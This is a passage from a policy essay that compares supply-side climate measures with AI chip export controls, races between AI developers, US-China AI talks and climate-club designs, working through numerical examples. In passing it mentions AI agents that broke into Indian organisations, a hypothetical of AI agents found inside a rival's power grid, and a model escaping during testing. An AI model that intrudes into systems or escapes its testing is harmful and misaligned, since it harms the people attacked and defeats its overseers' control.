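| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.5% | three quarters |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8% | one quarter |

Leakage tends to grow over time because a new field takes time to open, so other producers can do little in the first few months. Buyers also respond more strongly over time, for instance by replacing their cars, which tends to reduce leakage.

The formula assumes that the group making the cut is small. For a larger group, *s* must be multiplied by the outsiders' share of production. With both elasticities at 0.5, 62.5 per cent of the cut would last if the group produced 40 per cent of the world's oil, and all of it would last if the group were the only producer.

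Cuts in oil use also leak, because they lower the price and others then use more. The share of the cut that lasts is *s* / (*d* + *s*). If the elasticity of demand (*d*) is 0.3 and the elasticity of supply (*s*) is 0.1, a quarter of a small group's cut in its own use lasts, compared with three quarters of a cut in its own production. If the group cuts both by the same number of barrels, the price does not change and nothing leaks.

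A cut in production also creates a collective-action problem among producers. Suppose a group of producers supplies 5 per cent of the world's oil and cuts its output by a fifth. If the elasticity of demand is 0.3 and that of supply is 0.1, the group's revenue falls by about 18 per cent. Producers outside the group sell slightly more oil at a price 2.5 per cent higher, so their revenue rises by nearly 3 per cent.

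### Buying the deposits

In his 2012 article "Buy Coal!", the economist Bård Harstad proposed that countries concerned about the climate pay to close fossil-fuel deposits in countries that are not, choosing deposits that are barely worth exploiting.

Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, and closing the group's own fields would push the price to $80. Foreign fields with costs between $70 and $80 a barrel would then open. The group can buy the rights to those fields in advance and leave them shut. At the higher price, a field with costs of $78 would earn its owner only $2 a barrel, and the average for these fields would be about $5. Burning a barrel releases about 0.4 tonnes of CO2, which does $80 of harm at $200 a tonne. Once the group owns every field in that range, the higher price brings no new oil to market. In Harstad's model, the group can then reach the best outcome for the world without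 persuading anyone else to join.

When countries try to buy oil fields to keep the oil in the ground, owners may hold out for more money, and a later government may take the fields back. The buyers also have to agree on who pays. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave more than 800 million barrels under Yasuní National Park if other countries gave it $3.6 billion, about $4 a barrel or roughly $10 per tonne of CO2. It had received about $13 million when it abandoned the plan in 2013. In 2023 Ecuador's voters chose to stop drilling there without that payment.

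### Sinn's warning

In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn warned that climate policy could speed up the extraction of fossil fuels, an effect he called the green paradox. An owner who can sell a barrel of oil for $60 now or $100 in ten years will wait if the interest rate is 5 per cent, because $100 in ten years is worth $61 today. If governments announce policies that will lower the future price to $80, waiting is worth only $49, and the owner sells now. A ban on drilling from a fixed date would have a stronger effect, since oil still in the ground on that date would be worth nothing.

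But pumping faster usually means drilling more wells, and few companies will pay for a well they may soon have to close. The evidence for Sinn's argument is mixed. In 1990 the United States announced limits on sulphur pollution from power stations that would start in 1995. The economists Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf found that coal prices fell before the limits took effect, as the argument predicts, but found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal.

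### OPEC and the producers' treaties

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has the longest record of limiting supply, although its aim was to raise prices rather than cut emissions. The price of oil rose from about $3 to nearly $12 a barrel in the winter of 1973–74, and more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution. Drivers bought smaller cars and France built nuclear power stations, while oil companies opened fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. OPEC's output fell from about 31 million barrels a day in 1979 to 16 million in 1985. World consumption fell by about 5 million barrels a day, roughly a third of OPEC's cut. This is only a rough test of the formula, because a recession also reduced demand and OPEC made some of its cut in response.

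OPEC's members also struggled to keep their promises. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that they exceeded their combined quota 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia cut its output by about three quarters in the early 1980s to hold up the price, then gave up, and the price collapsed in 1986.

Climate-minded producers have much less market power. Denmark and Costa Rica founded the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance in 2021, and its full members agree to stop licensing new exploration. Costa Rica has never produced oil commercially, and the other full members produce very little. Separately, campaigners want a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty that would stop new projects and manage the decline of old ones. By late 2025, 18 governments supported it, mostly those of small island states, with Colombia the most important producer among them. After the UN climate summit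 in Brazil ended without the timetable for leaving fossil fuels that more than 80 countries had wanted, Colombia and the Netherlands called an international conference on the subject for April 2026.

No major oil exporter had joined either effort. The Stockholm Environment Institute and its partners calculated in 2025 that governments planned to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The leakage formula applies in full when the members are this small.

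### Three places to restrict chips

AI chips come much closer to the case of a sole producer. Governments restrict them at three stages of the supply chain.

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell China its EUV machines, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict China's access to other chipmaking tools. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to.

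The second is manufacture. TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for restricted Chinese companies, but a company can conceal its role by ordering through another firm. A laboratory that took apart a leading Huawei AI chip found parts made by TSMC. In January 2025 the United States tightened the checks that foundries and chip packagers must make. A foundry must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is on an approved list or other evidence rebuts the presumption.

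The third is the finished chip. American officials rate each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it does per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 16,000. Exporters generally need a licence to send China a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. US law also covers many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so it reaches chips made in Taiwan.

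### From October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Change in US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools sent to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and on more tools |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits |
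| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, and licences for five more countries |

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, described the December 2024 changes as an attempt to delay China's AI development and impair its chip industry.

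President Trump partly reversed course in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200. The January rule capped each company's exports to China at half of what it sold to American customers and required the chips to pass independent tests in the United States. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters, also lists a 25 per cent tariff. The H200 is two generations old but still useful. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on chips of its generation.

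China then became the obstacle by restricting imports to encourage its companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries as late as July. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of this generation of chips in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

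Two days later a new rule closed another route. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million points of capacity to Chinese-owned companies.

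The limit is equivalent to 750 H100s, at 16,000 points each. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot get round the limit by spreading a training run over several connected sites. The limit still allows large training runs. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that calculate as fast as an H100. A company renting 750 H100s could do as much computing in about five months. It could not do a run at today's frontier, which takes tens of thousands of chips.

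### What the controls have done

The controls have clearly encouraged smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated its scale in two ways. The first scales up the number of chips found in court cases and news investigations, assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

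The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute but only 3 per cent of the world's. Smuggling also roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. The H20 ban probably explains some of that increase, since the *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in the three months the ban lasted. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

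Chinese companies also stocked up before deadlines, much as Sinn expected of oil owners. China accounted for 14 per cent of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, shortly before new Dutch limits took full effect. ASML attributed part of the jump to old Chinese orders that it could finally fill because other customers had postponed theirs. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory, and Epoch AI estimates that what remained, with memory smuggled in 2025, would be enough for about 430,000 of its chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to be gone by the end of the year, whereas chipmaking machines can last for decades.

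The effect on China's own chip output looks large. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them this year.

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

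Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is the tightest constraint. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026, so by refusing to admit them China gave up a lot of computing power to protect its chipmakers.

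These estimates do not show what Huawei would have achieved without the controls. It might have ordered better chips from TSMC, but Chinese customers might also have kept buying from Nvidia, leaving Huawei with a smaller business. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Huawei's chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Although the controls kept the Chinese market short of computing power, they may also have given Huawei a bigger share of it.

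The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months. Chinese developers have had smuggled and rented chips, chips they bought legally before the rules changed, and methods that other laboratories published. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and the United States banned its export to China in 2023.

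A shortage of chips may limit how many customers a company can serve more than it limits how good its best model is. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker demand could also explain that gap, so it is weak evidence at most.

### Oil wells and lithography machines

The two kinds of supply differ most in how hard it is to replace a missing supplier.

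| | Fossil fuels | Lithography machines for the best chips | Finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers** | Scores of producers | One | One dominant manufacturer and a few designers |
| **Substitutes** | Other producers' fuel, and increasingly solar power and batteries | Older machines, at higher cost | Weaker Chinese chips, or smuggled and rented ones |
| **Detection** | Easy: wells, mines and tankers are visible | Easy: each machine fills dozens of freight containers and needs the maker's engineers | Hard for one server, easier for a large data centre |
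| **Time to build an alternative** | Months for some shale wells, up to ten years for offshore fields | More than a decade | A few years for a factory, longer without the best machines |

Controls on chipmaking machines are the strongest and last the longest. Somala and Bye expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML needed well over a decade to get from a prototype to mass production, although those following it know that the method works.

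Controls on finished chips are weaker because the chips are small, valuable and made in the millions. The controls also depend on other governments, since a chip may pass through several countries before it reaches its user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies there if their suppliers report the sales.

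Substitutes have opposite effects in the two cases. A limit on oil succeeds if it leads drivers to buy electric cars, but a limit on Nvidia's chips fails, at least in part, if it leads Chinese companies to buy Huawei's.

### A cut or an advantage

The biggest difference is that limits on fossil fuels aim to reduce the world's total, while chip controls mostly aim to keep one country ahead of another. In this respect, chip controls resemble an oil embargo against one buyer. Suppose TSMC makes 100 AI chips a year and sells 70 to American companies, 20 to Chinese ones and 10 to others. If the United States blocks the Chinese sales, the other customers buy those chips too, and the Americans end up with about 87, while the world total stays at 100.

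The terms of the H200 sales fit this aim. They protected supply for American customers and capped China's purchases relative to theirs, but they didn't limit how many chips anyone could make or how fast an American company could train a model. The rules can therefore intensify a race even if they slow one competitor. They can also give the leader time to be careful, though the leader decides whether to use it that way. The country subject to the controls may also see them as hostile. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the November curbs would test the détente between the two governments.

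The same supply chain could instead help rivals check each other's promises. If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used for training, sales records from TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers would show roughly who had how many chips. But current records are too imprecise for that. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap large enough to hide 13 clusters of 100,000.

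Large clusters are harder to hide than the chips inside them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of such a site. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Inspectors could start with sites like these and use sales records to look for missing chips.

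Using the supply chain to count China's chips conflicts with using it to restrict them. Outsiders can count the chips China buys from Nvidia using the company's records, but they have no such records for chips Huawei makes with Chinese tools and memory. Tight controls keep China's total down today but give it more reason to build a supply chain that outsiders can't track. By Epoch AI's estimates, that will take until at least the 2030s, so foreign suppliers' records could cover most of China's best chips for only a few more years.

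## Who has to agree: companies or states?

In 2026, the promises to slow AI development came from companies, although governments decide who may buy advanced chips. In climate policy, governments promise to cut emissions, most of which come from companies and households.

### Why states sign the climate treaties

A government can tax fuel, license power stations and set standards for cars and buildings, so it can promise to change a whole country's emissions. An oil company can't make that promise. If Shell stopped selling petrol in Germany, drivers would fill up at other stations, whereas a German fuel tax applies at every station. States are also accountable to one another for what happens on their territory, and national emissions are counted within the same borders.

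Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Each member sets its own target, but must submit a climate plan every five years, make each plan more ambitious than the last, and report its emissions and progress. Missing the target does not by itself break the treaty, and the committee of experts that looks into lapses cannot punish anyone. Barrett's models predict roughly this combination of wide membership and mild obligations.

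Countries' latest climate plans set targets for 2035. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried out their plans in full, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. Ten years earlier the forecasts were 3 to 3.5°C, though cheaper solar power probably explains some of the improvement. The plans would cut global emissions by about 15 per cent between 2019 and 2035, while limiting warming to 2°C would require a cut of 35 per cent. The 15 per cent figure still includes the American pledge. The United States, the second-largest emitter, left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice, and faces no penalty under it.

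Company pledges have added some clean power but done little to limit fossil fuels. Companies signed contracts for a record 62 gigawatts of clean electricity in 2024, according to BloombergNEF, and these contracts help wind and solar developers borrow. Promises to sell less fuel have not lasted as well. BP said in 2020 that it would cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030, lowered the figure to 25 per cent in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. An alliance of banks that had promised to align their lending with net zero emissions closed in October 2025, after the largest American banks had left. Even a pledge that a company keeps may not reduce total emissions much. An oil company that sells a field responsible for 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year can report a cut of 10 million tonnes while the buyer keeps pumping.

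### Why AI companies act first

AI developers can make promises that no government could yet make for them, because they have the models, the staff who understand them and the records of what went wrong. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* that power over AI has moved from public to private hands. Universities released most of the notable machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The US government gave $1.5 billion to non-military university research on AI in 2021, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades ago.

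Chesterman's figures stop in 2022, before the present boom, and they measure research, not legal authority. But they explain why officials usually have to ask the developer how dangerous an unreleased model is. Chesterman adds that most states regulate too little because they fear driving innovation abroad. The tragedy, in his account, is that those best able to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those who most want regulation have the least power. He also recalls the dilemma David Collingridge described about half a century ago, that a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows its harms, but slow and costly to control once they are clear.

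States can still overrule companies. Between 2020 and 2023 China's government forced its technology companies to obey it, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value, and Alibaba split into six units. According to Prospect's *Jensen Huang*, Trump boasted that his pressure had made Nvidia reinstate Huang as chief executive. A developer also needs permits and a grid connection for a data centre that uses as much power as a city, and its supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips.

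Governments may not want to use this power for restraint. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them. She gives the example of the internet, which the United States preferred to privatise so it could use American companies' dominance to monitor other countries, rather than cooperate with them on regulation. Governments face a similar temptation with AI, because their armies and intelligence agencies want the most capable systems. But companies and their governments do not always have the same interests. Huang, for example, openly opposed the American chip controls.

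Reis wants more attention given to a third group, the researchers and engineers, who have bargaining power because they are scarce, well paid and able to leave. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. Reis concedes that resistance seems to have weakened since then. Her position paper does not measure how often such campaigns succeed, but OpenAI's staff did get Brockman to withdraw his planned second gift to Leading the Future.

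### A race inside a race

AI companies race one another within the United States and within China, and the two governments also race each other. A rule that ends the race between companies may not end the race between governments.

Suppose two countries each have two developers. A developer that races takes 10 units of business from its rival at home and 4 in total from the two developers abroad. It also creates a danger that leaves each of the four developers, itself included, 3 units worse off. Racing therefore leaves a developer 11 units better off, whatever the others do, so all four race. The business they take from one another cancels out, and the danger leaves each of them 12 units worse off than if nobody had raced.

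Suppose one government forbids its two developers to race. Together they give up the 8 they would have taken from abroad but avoid 12 of danger to themselves, so they are 4 better off even if the other country does not do the same. If racing let each developer take 8 from abroad instead of 4, the pair would give up 16 to avoid 12, and the ban would leave them 4 worse off. The table gives the combined result for one country's two developers.

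| | Each racer takes 4 from abroad | Each racer takes 8 from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain their developers | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country does | −20 | −28 |
| Neither does | −24 | −24 |
| Only the other country does | −4 | 4 |

In the left-hand column, a country benefits from passing a national law on its own, so no treaty is necessary. In the right-hand column, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold between the two cases is 6, where the business taken from abroad equals the danger a racing developer adds for the two companies at home.

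A government should also count the harm to people who don't own an AI company. If each racing developer does a further 5 of harm to the public at home, the law avoids 22 of harm instead of 12 and is worth having in both columns. If the government wants its companies to stay ahead for military reasons, the value of that lead counts against the law. Much of the argument over whether America would be worse off acting alone is about the size of these two numbers, and nobody has measured either.

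### What an American law would settle

A binding US federal law would deal with most of the domestic race. It would cover companies that refused to hold back as well as those that volunteered, without the antitrust risk of an agreement between rivals. It would also cover the five best-resourced frontier developers, which are all American.

Proposals for such a law differ widely. Amodei wants developers to keep building under a speed limit. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Either law would leave Chinese developers free to continue and could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded. A later Congress could also repeal it.

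The most common objection is that restraint would give China the lead. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American labs must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

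How quickly China would catch up depends on where its progress comes from. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and a law halves their speed. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, they catch up in 18 months. But Chinese developers also learn from methods and models that others publish. If half their speed depends on how fast the American frontier moves, they slow to three quarters of full speed and need 36 months. The objection is strongest if Chinese developers don't need American ideas and the law lasts longer than the American lead.

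Chinese developers also face rules. Since 2023 they have had to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, mainly so that the state can control political content. Beijing can therefore hold up a release, but the rules don't limit how capable a model may be.

### Washington and Beijing since September

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent made the proposal in Manhattan on 20 September, under which the two countries would alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry later described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations, according to *China,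 US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that week. They agreed on the alert channel and on a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

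An alert channel can prevent a misunderstanding without slowing anyone down. Suppose a government finds a rival country's AI agents inside its power grid and thinks it equally likely that they came by accident or on purpose. Suppose the rival would report 90 per cent of accidents and falsely report 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A warning would then lower the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 50 to 25 per cent, while the absence of one would raise it to 87.5 per cent. The channel therefore works only if both sides use it promptly, since its existence makes silence more suspicious. The developer also has to notice the accident and tell its own government first.

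On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two countries share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a related proposal that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring in the companies, which hold the test results.

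Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The report adds that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding broadens an earlier one. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, or whether an officer would have to approve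 each strike or only the operation as a whole.

The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. There is no confirmed account of what that round produced. The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The wider relationship suggests how slowly this may go. The two militaries held working meetings on crisis communications and encounters at sea in November, but progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Ships and aircraft are also much easier to see than a training run. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.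 For now the dialogue covers accidents, testing and military use, but not the speed of development.

### Clubs with a price for staying out

If not all governments will accept binding limits, a smaller group can reward countries that join and penalize those that don't. In his 2015 article "Climate Clubs", the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price, trade freely with one another and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

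Suppose joining a climate club would cost a country $4 billion a year and spare it $0.5 billion of climate damage. Without a penalty, it stays out. If it sells $200 billion of goods a year to the club and its exporters have to absorb a 3 per cent tariff, staying out costs it $6 billion, so it joins. Any tariff above 1.75 per cent would be enough. In Nordhaus's simulations, small tariffs held a large club together at a modest carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, but a price of $100 was much harder to sustain. He left out retaliation by countries facing the tariff, which could make a real club more expensive. The G7 countries launched the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no such tariff on non-members.

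The European Union's carbon border charge covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to report the emissions from producing these goods from October 2023 and began to owe money on them in January 2026. The charge rises gradually as European factories lose their free emissions permits. If making a tonne of steel emits 1.5 tonnes of CO2, matching the EU's benchmark for free permits, and carbon costs €80 a tonne, the importer would owe €3 for 2026 and €120 once the full charge applies in 2034. The charge on dirtier steel is higher from the start.

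Importers can deduct from the EU's charge any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government that charges for carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 that provides for its own carbon market. The EU hoped for this response, though Turkey had other reasons too. India, China and Russia have objected to the charge. Importers will not buy their first certificates until 2027, so the evidence so far is about how governments prepared for the charge, not how much carbon it saved. A steelmaker with one clean mill and one dirty one could also send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without cutting its emissions.

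Several proposals would build a club around AI. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether each country enforces agreed safety standards on its developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with uncertified countries' AI and would stop selling those countries chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published in 2024, would have members regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits with others and use their control over the chip supply to stop outsiders undercutting them. Chesterman's version is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy if they promise not to make weapons with it.

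Chesterman also explains why the nuclear comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons need specific materials, are expensive to build and are hard to hide, while AI takes many forms and may be neither expensive nor hard to hide. The agency's founders negotiated while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, and AI has had no comparable disaster.

Chips might be a stronger membership benefit than tariff-free trade, because outsiders have few other suppliers. But a benefit changes behaviour only if it depends on what a country does. China faces chip controls whether or not its developers are careful, so the controls don't make restraint more attractive. Suppose full access to the best chips is worth 10 to China. If Washington offered that access in return for verified restraint, restraint would be worth 10 more, which exceeds the 4 that a country gains by racing alone in the right-hand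 column. Keeping export controls out of the September talks removed the most obvious thing to trade. The offer may also be losing value, since Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips. And if China took the chips and then broke its word, Washington could not get them back.

### Who has no seat

Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same formal standing in the UN climate talks as China. The talks work by consensus because the parties never agreed on rules for voting. Small island states used their equal standing to get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement, and poorer countries used theirs to win a fund for loss and damage from climate change in 2022, although rich countries have put little money into it so far. Vanuatu led the campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, which advised in 2025 that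 states have legal duties to protect the climate and may owe reparations if they breach them. Consensus also lets oil exporters block decisions that vulnerable countries want.

Most countries that AI will affect have no frontier developer, no part in the US–China dialogue and no vote on the laws that American states or Congress may pass. The Indian organisations that AI agents broke into had to learn of it from the companies responsible. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue open to every member state, but neither can tell a developer what to do. Chesterman notes that international organisations are built for states and often oppose giving companies a direct role, so the companies that know most about the technology cannot easily take part.

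A few countries have some leverage because of what they own. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but it has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting a UN role in governing military AI. The Dutch foreign minister also rejected an American bill that would tighten limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China, and said that export controls were his country's own decision. Bangladesh and Kenya have no comparable asset to bargain with. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. Such models let countries use AI on their own terms, but don't let them decide how future models are built.

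Countries that use AI but don't develop it could bargain together. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in each of 60 such countries, and meeting a safety standard would cost it $200 million a year. If only one country requires the standard, the developer would do better to leave that market. If all 60 require it, leaving would lose the developer $6 billion a year, so it complies. The standard would protect these countries from unsafe products sold in their markets, but not from a model that escaped during testing in California or Hangzhou.
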